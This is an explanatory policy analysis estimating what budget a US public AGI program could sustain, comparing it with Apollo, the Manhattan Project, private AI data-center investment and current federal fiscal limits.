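All these results are upper limits on what the money could buy. A real program would also have to pay researchers, run thousands of smaller experiments and operate the finished model. Berg and Ho acknowledge that large training runs require preparatory runs, which take time, and that so much extra demand could raise the price of chips.

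### The estimate for 2027 and its power supply

The post's best-known number, 2 × 10²⁹ operations, is larger than the result of this sum. Berg and Ho conclude that a national project could complete a training run of that size by the end of 2027, about two years ahead of the existing trend.

This conclusion also draws on an estimate of how many chips the government could gather by taking over private ones. The estimate puts the value of AI training hardware already in the United States at about $99 billion and projects that Nvidia's sales would add about $230 billion a year. Together, this hardware would equal 27 million H100s, which by the same estimate could do about 3 × 10²⁹ operations in 100 days.

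They do not show how they got from 1.2 × 10²⁹ and 3 × 10²⁹ to a headline figure of 2 × 10²⁹, which may be a middle value. But 27 million H100s would do about 1.8 × 10²⁹ operations under the assumptions in the table above, so the headline figure is easier to reproduce than 3 × 10²⁹.

The date depended on a project that started in 2025. A government that began spending in FY2027 would finish its third year of purchases in FY2029. It could move faster only by requisitioning chips that companies already own, and the $244 billion a year does not include compensation for those companies.

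Berg and Ho estimated that the chips, equivalent to 27 million H100s, would need 7.4 gigawatts of power, more than New York City's average electricity use of 5.7 gigawatts. They considered this feasible. Developers already planned to install 8.8 gigawatts of gas-fired power in 2027, and the government could use the Defense Production Act, which lets it put its own orders first. They estimated that the power plants would cost about $8 billion.

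The estimate of 7.4 gigawatts is probably much too low. At the efficiency of Van Nieuwerburgh's GB300 campus, the same amount of computing would need about 25 gigawatts. Later chips will use less power per operation, but the project's average chip would have to be more than three times as efficient as a GB300 to match the estimate. Berg and Ho list 40% utilization among their power assumptions, so they may have reduced the power in proportion. That reduction would be too large, because a chip that achieves 40% of its maximum speed still draws most of its maximum power.

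Data center costs support the same conclusion. Van Nieuwerburgh puts a gigawatt of AI data center at about $41 billion, so three years of spending at $245 billion a year would pay for about 18 gigawatts, twice the gas-fired capacity Berg and Ho were counting on. Power would be a serious constraint, at least if all the chips had to be in one place. Berg and Ho treat a single site as the worst case, and spreading the work over several sites would ease the problem.

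### How much are companies spending?

The most common measure of private AI investment is capital expenditure by the "hyperscalers", the companies that run the largest cloud data centers. Van Nieuwerburgh finds that five of them (Microsoft, Alphabet, Amazon, Oracle and Meta) spent about $97 billion on capital projects in 2020 and over $400 billion in 2025. He expects the total to exceed $800 billion in 2026, more than the cash these companies' operations bring in. *What Investment Data Implies about the AI Transition*, by Wachter and Wachter, gives a slightly lower figure of $380 billion for 2025 and reports forecasts that spending will roughly double.

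Dividing $800 billion by FY2026 GDP gives 2.5%, almost six times Apollo's share in FY1966. But the $800 billion is a poor measure of American AI investment. According to Goldman Sachs, it leaves out privately held companies and all foreign ones, and some of it has nothing to do with AI. The Federal Reserve (2026) notes that it also includes land. Epoch AI, which tracks the same five companies, counts their cash purchases of property and equipment, so a data center that another firm builds and leases to them is not counted as a purchase.

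Location matters most when calculating a share of US GDP, because the hyperscalers also build abroad. When Epoch AI estimates spending on networking equipment, it uses about 70% as the US share of their capital expenditure. Applying that share to the full $800 billion gives about $560 billion, or 1.7% of GDP.

National statistics offer a separate check. The economist Jason Furman (2026), in *The AI Boom's Two Engines*, puts US investment in data centers, computers and communications equipment at about $840 billion a year, or 2.5% of GDP. The figure is close to the hyperscaler total only by coincidence, because it covers every American business that buys a computer. To isolate the AI boom, Furman subtracts what the country would have spent if the 2015–2022 trend had continued. The remainder was 1.3% of GDP in the third quarter of 2026 and on track to reach 1.6% by the end of the year.

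| Measure for 2026 | $ billion per year | % of US GDP | Multiple of Apollo's FY1966 share |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI investment worldwide (Goldman Sachs forecast) | over 1,000 | over 3.1 | over 7 |
| US data centers, computers and communications equipment (Furman) | about 840 | about 2.5 | 6 |
| Five hyperscalers, worldwide | about 800 | 2.5 | 6 |
| Five hyperscalers, US part at 70% (calculated) | about 560 | 1.7 | 4 |
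| US investment above trend, third quarter (Furman) | about 430 | 1.3 | 3 |

The last two rows come closest to measuring US investment in AI, and they suggest it is between 1.3% and 1.7% of GDP. The 1.7% figure includes some hyperscaler spending on ordinary cloud computing, which inflates it, but it also leaves out other companies' spending. Furman's 1.3% would be too low if businesses had cut back on other computers to pay for AI.

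On either measure, private companies are putting three to four times Apollo's peak share of GDP into AI. Berg and Ho expected Nvidia to sell $230 billion of AI hardware in the United States each year, so their national project, at $244 billion a year, would have been roughly as large as the whole market. That $244 billion is already less than a third of what five companies are spending. They average $160 billion each, more than Apollo's $138 billion.

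A public program would also compete with these companies for chips, power and construction workers. Furman describes an economy already at full employment, in which construction is falling almost everywhere outside data centers and power. Over the past year, spending on other nonresidential construction fell 13% after adjusting for costs. The extra public demand would probably raise prices, so the program would get less computing than the sums above imply.

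Much of the money would also go abroad. Furman assumes that imports account for about 90% of spending on computers, 80% of spending on communications equipment and 10% of spending on data center construction, or 75% overall. This is why he estimates that the buildout has raised US GDP by only about 0.3%, even though spending on it is more than four times that amount. If a public program with a $138 billion budget bought the same mix, about $100 billion would pay for imports. A highway program of the same size would support far more work in the US.

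### The $10.3 trillion projection

Van Nieuwerburgh's paper for a September 2026 Brookings conference also includes a widely quoted projection for the whole American buildout. He estimates it will require $10.3 trillion from 2025 to 2032, an average of 3.63% of GDP a year.

The total covers buildings, power infrastructure and computing equipment in the United States. It assumes that developers finish 183 gigawatts of data center capacity by 2032 and another 118 gigawatts later. At $41 billion per gigawatt, the capacity finished by 2032 would cost about $7.5 trillion. The remaining $2.8 trillion, more than a quarter of the total, is therefore early spending on projects still under construction in 2032.

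The projection depends heavily on how many announced projects companies complete. According to EconoTimes' *AI Infrastructure Scenario Would Top Past U.S. Investment Booms by GDP Share* (2026), the model already assumes that another 227 gigawatts, or 43% of the pipeline, will never be finished. In a March 2026 draft, Van Nieuwerburgh had projected $8.2 trillion, or 2.8% of GDP a year. A 200-megawatt campus cost $8.2 billion in both versions, so the increase came from more construction rather than higher prices. Tiarsmith's *By 1873, The Railroad Boom Had Built Some Of The Largest Fortunes* (2026) gives a lower version of the estimate, $9 trillion and 3.22% of GDP, but it does not match the September paper.

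Van Nieuwerburgh finds that the buildout would be larger relative to the economy than earlier American investment booms. His figures for those booms changed between the two versions.

| Investment boom | March 2026 draft, average % of GDP | September 2026 paper, as EconoTimes reports it |
|---|---|---|
| Railroads | 2.4 (1865–1890) | 2.24 (1870–1890) |
| Electrification | 1.1 (1905–1925) | |
| Interstate highways | 1.6 (1956–1973) | |
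| Telecom and fiber | 0.8 (1996–2003) | 1.10 (1996–2003) |
| AI data centers, projected | 2.8 (2025–2032) | 3.63 (2025–2032) |

The 1.6% highway figure is too large to be for the interstate system alone, and it probably covers all road building by every level of government. An average of 1.6% over those eighteen years would add up to about 29% of one year's GDP. Federal interstate spending through 1995 added up to 7.6%, or about 8.6% with the states' share of construction. Comparing AI's 3.63% with the 1.6% is reasonable for comparing whole sectors, but quoting the 1.6% as the cost of the interstate program would be wrong.

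The railroad figure, by contrast, may be too low because it excludes locomotives and rolling stock. Van Nieuwerburgh said this in an October interview with Brookings, reported by EconoTimes, where he also said he had assembled the historical figures on different bases. The AI figure includes chips, which are about as essential to a data center as trains are to a railroad. The actual gap between railroads (2.24%) and AI (3.63%) may therefore be smaller.

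Britain's railway boom was larger relative to GDP than the AI projection. Aschenbrenner notes that private investment in British railways from 1841 to 1850 came to about 40% of one year's British GDP, or some 4% a year. The AI projection adds up to 29% over eight years.

That 29% is about nine times Apollo's cumulative share of 3.25%. At FY2026 GDP, Apollo's share would be $1.05 trillion, enough for about 26 gigawatts at current costs. The Manhattan Project's 0.99% would be $319 billion, enough for about 8 gigawatts. Both are small next to the projection's 183 gigawatts, although a government would need far less than that if it wanted only to train a few very large models and did not have to serve a billion users.

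Government programs and private booms also differ in who decides whether to continue. The $10.3 trillion is the sum of many companies' plans, and each company can cancel its own if the expected profits disappear. The total is evidence of what investors will finance when they expect a return, and therefore of what the economy can physically support. It is weak evidence of how much Congress would appropriate, or for how long.

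### New federal money and existing programs

The federal government already pays for AI through research grants, defense contracts and the national laboratories' supercomputers. Berg and Ho note that the Department of Energy has repeatedly compared AI to the Manhattan Project. In November 2025 President Trump created the department's Genesis Mission by executive order, to combine the laboratories' computers and scientific data into a shared platform for AI research.

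The executive order that created the Genesis Mission cannot appropriate money, so the mission adds to federal AI spending only if Congress gives the Department of Energy more than it would otherwise have received, or if the department moves money from other work. If a laboratory had already ordered a $500 million supercomputer and then assigned it to the mission, the mission's reported budget would rise by $500 million while federal spending stayed the same. Chips or software contributed by private companies would not count as federal spending.

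The same distinction applies to any federal AI total. A figure that adds up existing grants and contracts measures how much of the government's work involves AI, while the Manhattan Project and Apollo figures each measure the cost of a single directed program.

An AI program that spent $1 billion a year would take up about 0.003% of FY2026 GDP and 0.014% of federal outlays. Relative to the economy, it would be slightly smaller than the Human Genome Project at its peak. One year's spending would pay for about 24 megawatts of AI data center, roughly an eighth of one of Van Nieuwerburgh's 200-megawatt campuses. Matching Apollo's FY1966 share would take $138 billion a year.

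## What budget could a public AGI program keep for years?

Past programs suggest that a public AGI program could keep a budget of about 0.3% to 0.4% of GDP for roughly six years if Congress gave it high priority. That is $97 billion to $129 billion a year at FY2026 GDP. Apollo spent more than 0.3% of GDP for six years, and the Atomic Energy Commission spent about 0.4% or more for just as long. But the federal discretionary budget was about twice as large a share of GDP during Apollo as it is today.

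A program costing 0.1% of GDP, or $32 billion a year, would be easier to fit into the budget, but it would fall further behind private AI developers for as long as their spending grows faster than the economy.

### How much room is left in the budget?

Federal spending is a larger share of the economy than during Apollo, but Congress now decides only about a quarter of it each year, down from two-thirds. The FY1966 figures below come from CRS, and the projections from the Congressional Budget Office's *The Budget and Economic Outlook* (2026).

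| % of GDP | FY1966 | FY2026 (February projection) | FY2036 (projection) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Discretionary spending | 11.5 | 5.9 | 4.8 |
| Mandatory spending | 4.5 | 14.2 | 15.0 |
| Net interest | 1.2 | 3.3 | 4.6 |
| Receipts | 16.8 | 17.5 | 17.8 |
| Deficit | 0.5 | 5.8 | 6.7 |

The government also borrowed far less in the 1960s. Its deficit in FY1966 was 0.47% of GDP, only slightly more than what Apollo cost that year, 0.43%. In FY2026 the deficit was 6.2% of GDP, and a program with Apollo's share of GDP would have equaled about 7% of that deficit.

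Interest is taking up more of the budget each year. Net interest rose 8% in FY2026 to $1.05 trillion, a record 3.2% of GDP (Ma 2026, *U.S. debt interest payments hit $3 billion a day and jumped 8%*). The increase, about $80 billion, would have paid for more than half of a program costing 0.4% of GDP. About a third of the debt held by the public, more than $10 trillion, matures within a year, and the government must refinance it at current rates. Ten-year government bonds yielded more than 5% in October, while CBO had assumed 4.1% for 2026.

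The Committee for a Responsible Federal Budget, a group that campaigns for smaller deficits, estimates that interest will reach $2.8 trillion, or 5.9% of GDP, if yields stay about one percentage point above CBO's forecasts. Ma, who quotes the estimate, puts this at "the end of the decade", but the figures imply GDP of about $47 trillion, which CBO projects for 2036. The rise in interest from 3.2% to 5.9% of GDP would be almost seven times the cost of a program at 0.4% of GDP.

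Debt held by the public is about 100% of GDP, and CBO projects that it will reach 175% by 2056. With interest rates one percentage point higher, it would reach 222%, according to *CBO Issues Scary As Hell New Debt Projections* (2026), a press release from the Senate Budget Committee's Democrats.

### What would each share take from other programs?

The table below shows three program sizes as shares of CBO's projected FY2026 budgets for all discretionary spending ($1,880 billion), nondefense discretionary spending ($996 billion) and defense discretionary spending ($885 billion). The shares are calculated from these projections.

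| Program's share of GDP | $ billion per year | % of discretionary spending | % of nondefense part | % of defense part |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 32 | 1.7 | 3.2 | 3.6 |
| 0.4% | 129 | 6.9 | 12.9 | 14.6 |
| 0.8% | 258 | 13.7 | 25.9 | 29.1 |

CBO made these projections before the Iran war, so actual defense spending was probably somewhat higher.

To fund a program at 0.4% of GDP entirely from nondefense programs, Congress would have to cut them by an average of 13%. A program at 0.8% of GDP, the share writers often attribute to Apollo, would require cuts of more than a quarter.

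Apollo's FY1966 budget was 3.7% of discretionary spending. The same share today would be about $70 billion, or 0.22% of GDP, which is about half the $138 billion that would match Apollo's share of GDP. The $70 billion figure is probably a better guide to the political difficulty, because a program that depends on annual appropriations competes mainly with other discretionary programs.

This competition is likely to get harder. CBO projects that, under current law, discretionary spending will rise by only $2 billion between FY2026 and FY2027, and nondefense spending will fall. By FY2036, a program at 0.4% of GDP would take 8.3% of the discretionary budget. Annual appropriations are also often late. FY2027 began on October 1, but Congress had until December 11 to fund the government (Rainey, 2026, *Budget Deficit Tops $400 Billion in First Month of New Fiscal Year*).

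### Could the government simply borrow the money?

Congress can fund a new program without cutting others, and recent deficits suggest that it often does. The FY2026 deficit was about $137 billion larger than CBO had projected in February, roughly the cost of one year of spending at Apollo's share of GDP. One reason was lost tariff revenue. Reuters reports that the government refunded $145 billion after the Supreme Court struck down many of the tariffs. The Senate Budget Committee's Democrats cite a projection that the 2025 tax and spending law will add $4.7 trillion to deficits through 2035, more than four times the cost of the entire Apollo program when scaled to today's GDP.

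If the government borrowed the equivalent of Apollo's cumulative share, $1.05 trillion, at 5% interest, however, it would still owe about $52 billion a year in interest after the program ended. That is 0.16% of today's GDP, more than the annual cost of the smallest program in the table.

Supporters could argue that AGI would pay for itself by making the economy larger. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent made a similar argument about the federal debt in September, saying that "with 3% growth, we grow our way out of this." Federal receipts are about 17% of GDP, so a program costing 0.4% of GDP would recover its yearly cost if it made GDP about 2.4% higher than it would otherwise be. That is a modest gain for a technology that could do most intellectual work. But private developers may produce most of the gain without a public program, and only the growth added by the program would count toward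 recovering its cost.

### Apollo's budget, year by year, at today's GDP

A single peak figure doesn't show how quickly a program's budget rises and falls. The table below scales the annual costs published in The Space Review to FY2026 by dividing each by GDP for the same fiscal year and multiplying by FY2026 GDP of $32.2 trillion.

| Program year | Apollo's fiscal year | % of GDP | Same share of FY2026 GDP ($ billion) |
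|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1960 | 0.01 | 3 |
| 2 | 1961 | 0.05 | 17 |
| 3 | 1962 | 0.15 | 49 |
| 4 | 1963 | 0.32 | 104 |
| 5 | 1964 | 0.48 | 155 |
| 6 | 1965 | 0.45 | 145 |
| 7 | 1966 | 0.43 | 138 |
| 8 | 1967 | 0.40 | 130 |
| 9 | 1968 | 0.33 | 107 |
| 10 | 1969 | 0.25 | 81 |
| 11 | 1970 | 0.18 | 60 |
| 12 | 1971 | 0.10 | 32 |
| 13 | 1972 | 0.06 | 20 |
| 14 | 1973 | 0.01 | 4 |
| Total | | 3.25 | 1,045 |

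Apollo's $3.173 billion in FY1964 was 0.48% of that year's GDP of about $661 billion. The same share of a $32.2 trillion GDP is $155 billion.

Raising Dreier's 2019 figure for Apollo, $641.4 billion, in line with GDP since then gives a second total of about $960 billion. The two totals differ by 9%, which is small compared with the other uncertainties.

The table holds GDP at its FY2026 level. If a program started in FY2027 and GDP grew about 4% a year, as CBO's projections imply, matching Apollo's peak share in the fifth year would cost almost $190 billion.

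Apollo's budget grew about ninefold between its second and fifth years, roughly doubling each year. It then fell every year as a share of GDP. The Congressional Research Service found the same pattern of rapid growth and decline in the Manhattan Project and energy research.

### Why might a fixed share of GDP fall behind?

The cost of training the most advanced AI models is rising 3.5-fold a year, according to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, updated in November 2026. Epoch AI had earlier estimated growth of 2.4-fold a year since 2016. A training cost that matched Apollo's second-year budget of $17 billion and then grew 3.5-fold a year would reach about $750 billion in the fifth year, when Apollo's budget peaked at $155 billion. The training cost would be $2.6 trillion a year later.

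Training runs cost much less than that today, so a public program could pay for them for longer. Starting from $1 billion today, the cost of a run would reach $129 billion, or 0.4% of GDP, in just under four years at the faster growth rate and about five and a half years at the slower one.

Developers' total spending on computing is closer to the size of a public program. Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on computing and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, an annual rate of almost $40 billion, according to Epoch AI's *The finances of AI*. Its spending has been growing fourfold a year, and if that growth continued, the annual rate would pass Apollo's $138 billion in less than a year. The comparison is imperfect because Anthropic mostly rents its computers and uses many of them to serve customers. A government that bought its own could use them for several years.

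Under a fixed share of GDP, the amount of computing that a program can buy each year depends on two growth rates:

Yearly growth in computing bought = real GDP growth × improvement in chips per dollar

If the program's budget stayed a fixed share of GDP, it would grow about 2% a year in real terms. Chips provide about 49% more computing per dollar each year, so the program could buy about 1.02 × 1.49 = 1.52 times as much computing as the year before. The computing used to train frontier models has been growing faster, at fivefold a year.

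The program would also keep the chips it had already bought. If it used all of them together, its capacity in the fourth year would be about 8.3 times its capacity in the first (1 + 1.52 + 1.52² + 1.52³). Frontier training runs would become 125 times as large over the same three years, so the program would fall behind by a factor of about 15.

A public program's lead in computing would be temporary. At the prices in the updated version of Berg and Ho's calculation, a year of spending at Apollo's FY1966 share would buy computing equal to about 3.5 million H100 chips. That is more than twice the capacity of the largest known AI data center, SpaceXAI's Colossus 2, which Epoch AI puts at 1.5 million. But Epoch AI expects Meta's Hyperion center to reach 3.7 million by January 2028. Since a gigawatt-scale center takes about two years to build, a program first funded in FY2027 might not open its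 own until after Hyperion reaches that size.

The growth in private spending cannot continue indefinitely either. Worldwide AI investment already equals about 3% of US GDP. If it grew as quickly as training costs, it would reach about 38% of US GDP in two years and exceed 100% in three. The largest cloud companies have been raising their capital expenditure more slowly, by about 70% a year.

Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) explains how the leading developers have grown faster than the industry. Anthropic and OpenAI probably used only 15% to 20% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, so they could grow by taking a larger share. If they grew a third faster than the industry, as in one illustration, their share would reach about 80% within five years. After that, they could keep growing fourfold a year only if the industry more than doubled its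 investment annually. Epoch AI considers that feasible only if AI greatly accelerates economic growth.

A program funded at a fixed share of GDP therefore falls behind private AI investment only while that investment grows faster than GDP. If private investment levels off as a share of GDP, the program will keep pace but not catch up. If AI makes the economy grow much faster, the program's budget will grow with it.

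### What would it cost to keep a program running?

A program could spend heavily at first and then continue at a lower level. Epoch AI estimates that a one-gigawatt AI data center costs $0.9 billion a year to operate, compared with roughly $40 billion to build. But the chips soon become outdated. The main computing racks cost about $23 billion per gigawatt at Van Nieuwerburgh's prices, so replacing them every four years would cost $5.8 billion a year. Replacement and operation together would cost about $6.7 billion a year per gigawatt.

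At that rate, 0.1% of GDP would keep nearly 5 gigawatts of data centers running with reasonably new chips. Building them at 0.1% of GDP would take about six years, by which time the first chips would be out of date. At 0.3%, two years would be enough. A short surge followed by a lower, steady budget therefore makes more sense for AI than constant low spending.

These calculations leave out the cost of research staff, who accounted for 29% to 49% of development costs in Epoch AI's study of models such as GPT-4. Their share would probably be lower in a program this large, but paying them would still reduce the number of gigawatts it could support.

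### What have supporters and critics said?

In November 2024 the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission made a public AGI program its top recommendation to Congress. Berg and Ho quote its proposal for a program dedicated to "racing to and acquiring an Artificial General Intelligence capability." The wording doesn't specify a budget, duration or test of success, and the comparison with the Manhattan Project could imply spending of either $68 billion or $122 billion a year.

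Berg and Ho assume ample investment and political support so that they can study physical limits, such as chips and power. Their calculation is therefore not evidence that Congress would provide $244 billion a year. They do not recommend a national project or predict that one will happen.

The most direct fiscal objection to a public AGI program applies to any large new program. Maya MacGuineas, who leads the Committee for a Responsible Federal Budget, asked Congress in November 2026 to avoid new deficit spending and to plan to cut deficits roughly in half, though she was not discussing AI. Halving the FY2026 deficit would require about $1 trillion a year in spending cuts or new revenue, and a program costing 0.4% of GDP would add 13% to that amount.

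A defense program would probably fit the administration's plans better than a civilian one. According to CRS, the president's FY2027 budget request would increase defense spending and cut most nondefense discretionary spending. Placing the program in the defense budget might also affect who could use its results.

### How well does AGI fit the comparison?

The Congressional Research Service compares the Manhattan Project, Apollo and energy research by three criteria besides funding: whether policymakers perceived a threat, whether the goal was clear, and who would use the technology.

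The Commission's recommendation assumes a threat, since it describes a race with a rival. A race could help a program win its first appropriations, as it did for Apollo. Keeping them might be harder, because opinions about who is ahead can change quickly. AI also differs from the Moon landing because some people regard the technology itself as dangerous. As AI becomes more capable, the case for the program and the case for stopping it may both seem stronger.

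AGI fits the second criterion poorly. Anyone could see whether an astronaut had walked on the Moon or a bomb had exploded, but people disagree about how much work an AI system must be able to do, and how reliably, before it counts as AGI. Measured progress has also been gradual. Since the first reasoning models appeared in September 2024, the best score on Epoch AI's capabilities index has risen steadily, by 14 points a year, with no obvious point at which to declare the goal reached.

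If a public AGI program had no agreed end point, legislators could stop funding it at any time without abandoning something half-built, as they did with energy research, or it could continue indefinitely, as the nuclear arsenal did. Congress could avoid some of this problem by funding specific items, such as a training run of a certain size or a fixed number of data centers, much as it once funded a list of plants for the Atomic Energy Commission.

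A public AGI program differs most from the Manhattan Project and Apollo on the third criterion. No company was going to build an atomic bomb or fly to the Moon with its own money, but AI developers already have customers. Anthropic's annualized revenue rose from $9 billion to $30 billion in the first quarter of 2026, and OpenAI's president testified that the company would spend $50 billion on computing that year. Epoch AI concluded in August that a lack of financing was unlikely to be the immediate obstacle to the growth of frontier computing.

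A public program would therefore need a purpose that private companies do not serve, such as developing military systems or doing unprofitable safety research. Those purposes could justify public money, but they might not require matching the largest private budgets. The Congressional Research Service notes a related objection to government energy research, that by backing one technology the government may choose which one succeeds instead of leaving that to the market.

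### Did the peaks reach a political ceiling?

The Manhattan Project, the Atomic Energy Commission, Apollo and the interstate highways each peaked at between 0.38% and 0.50% of GDP, though they had different purposes and funding sources and one was secret. The similarity could mean that about 0.5% of GDP is the political limit for a single American program. Interstate spending offers some support for this, since it stalled in 1960 when legislators resisted a larger tax increase.

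The accounts mostly show what the programs spent, so they are weak evidence of the most Congress would have approved. A program's spending may peak because its engineers have finished the expensive work, as Apollo's largely had. Army spending on tanks averaged about 0.7% of GDP during World War II, and NASA as a whole reached 0.76% in peacetime.

A budget ceiling could still exist without any recorded refusals, because agencies may ask only for what they expect to get. The spending peaks are good evidence of what Congress has accepted, but spending data alone cannot establish the most it would accept.

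### Would a security threat free much more money?

The federal budget can expand quickly when leaders believe the country is in danger. After the September 11 attacks, discretionary spending rose from 6.2% of GDP in FY2001 to 7.5% in FY2005. That increase was more than three times the cost of a program at 0.4% of GDP, though it paid for wars and many other activities. The budget also grew in response to a non-military threat, the pandemic, when mandatory spending jumped from 12.8% of GDP in FY2019 to 21.3% in FY2020. If legislators came to see AGI as decisive for national survival, 0.8% of GDP would be affordable.

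But emergencies are a poor basis for a long budget, since the spending may not last. Mandatory spending had fallen back to 13.7% of GDP by FY2023. An emergency could also leave an AI program with much less to buy. Berg and Ho point out that a war over Taiwan might prompt a national project but would make it less likely that Nvidia could supply all the chips.

Berg and Ho add that such a crisis would give the government a stronger reason to push ahead, and it could requisition chips already in the United States. That would help with a single large training run, but not with replacing the program's chips year after year, which would be the main expense in a lasting budget.

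### Would a smaller budget with its own tax last longer?

The interstate program, which had its own fuel tax, outlasted both Apollo and the Manhattan Project. A public AGI program could similarly be funded by a levy on AI investment. Raising $32 billion a year, or 0.1% of GDP, would require a levy of about 6% on the roughly $560 billion that the five largest cloud companies are spending in the United States. Unlike the fixed fuel tax, a percentage levy would raise more as private developers spent more, so the program would be less likely to fall behind.

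The same link would make the revenue unstable. If the AI boom ended, the levy would bring in less just when the government might want to buy cheap chips or continue research that companies had dropped. AI developers would also have good reason to oppose the levy, because unlike drivers, who paid for roads they could use, they would be paying for a possible competitor. They might accept it more readily if they could use the program's computers or safety research.

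The historical evidence suggests that dedicated revenue does more than a small budget to keep a program funded. The interstates, which had dedicated revenue, peaked at about the same share of GDP as Apollo, while Congress cancelled the Super Collider despite its far smaller budget. A program at 0.1% of GDP would be easier to afford, but it would still need continued support from legislators.

### Are there too few cases to infer anything?

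Writers compare AGI with the Manhattan Project and Apollo because those programs are famous, and they are famous partly because they were large and succeeded. A list chosen this way is weak evidence of how often governments sustain such budgets. Even a fair sample of this size would not establish a maximum, because if five programs came from the same distribution, the fifth would have a one-in-five chance of exceeding the other four. An AGI program also may not come from the same distribution as programs to build bombs, rockets and roads.

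This criticism is correct about ceilings and probabilities, but the cases can still show what is possible, since that takes only one example. Apollo shows that Congress can openly sustain a budget of this size even when most people doubt it is worth the money. The much less famous expansion of the Atomic Energy Commission shows something similar.

Based on the precedents, a planner could reasonably consider a budget of 0.3% to 0.4% of GDP for about six years. The precedents don't show how likely a program is to get that much, and the smaller discretionary budget has probably made it less likely. A program that depended on that level of funding would need a plan for the year in which Congress provided less.
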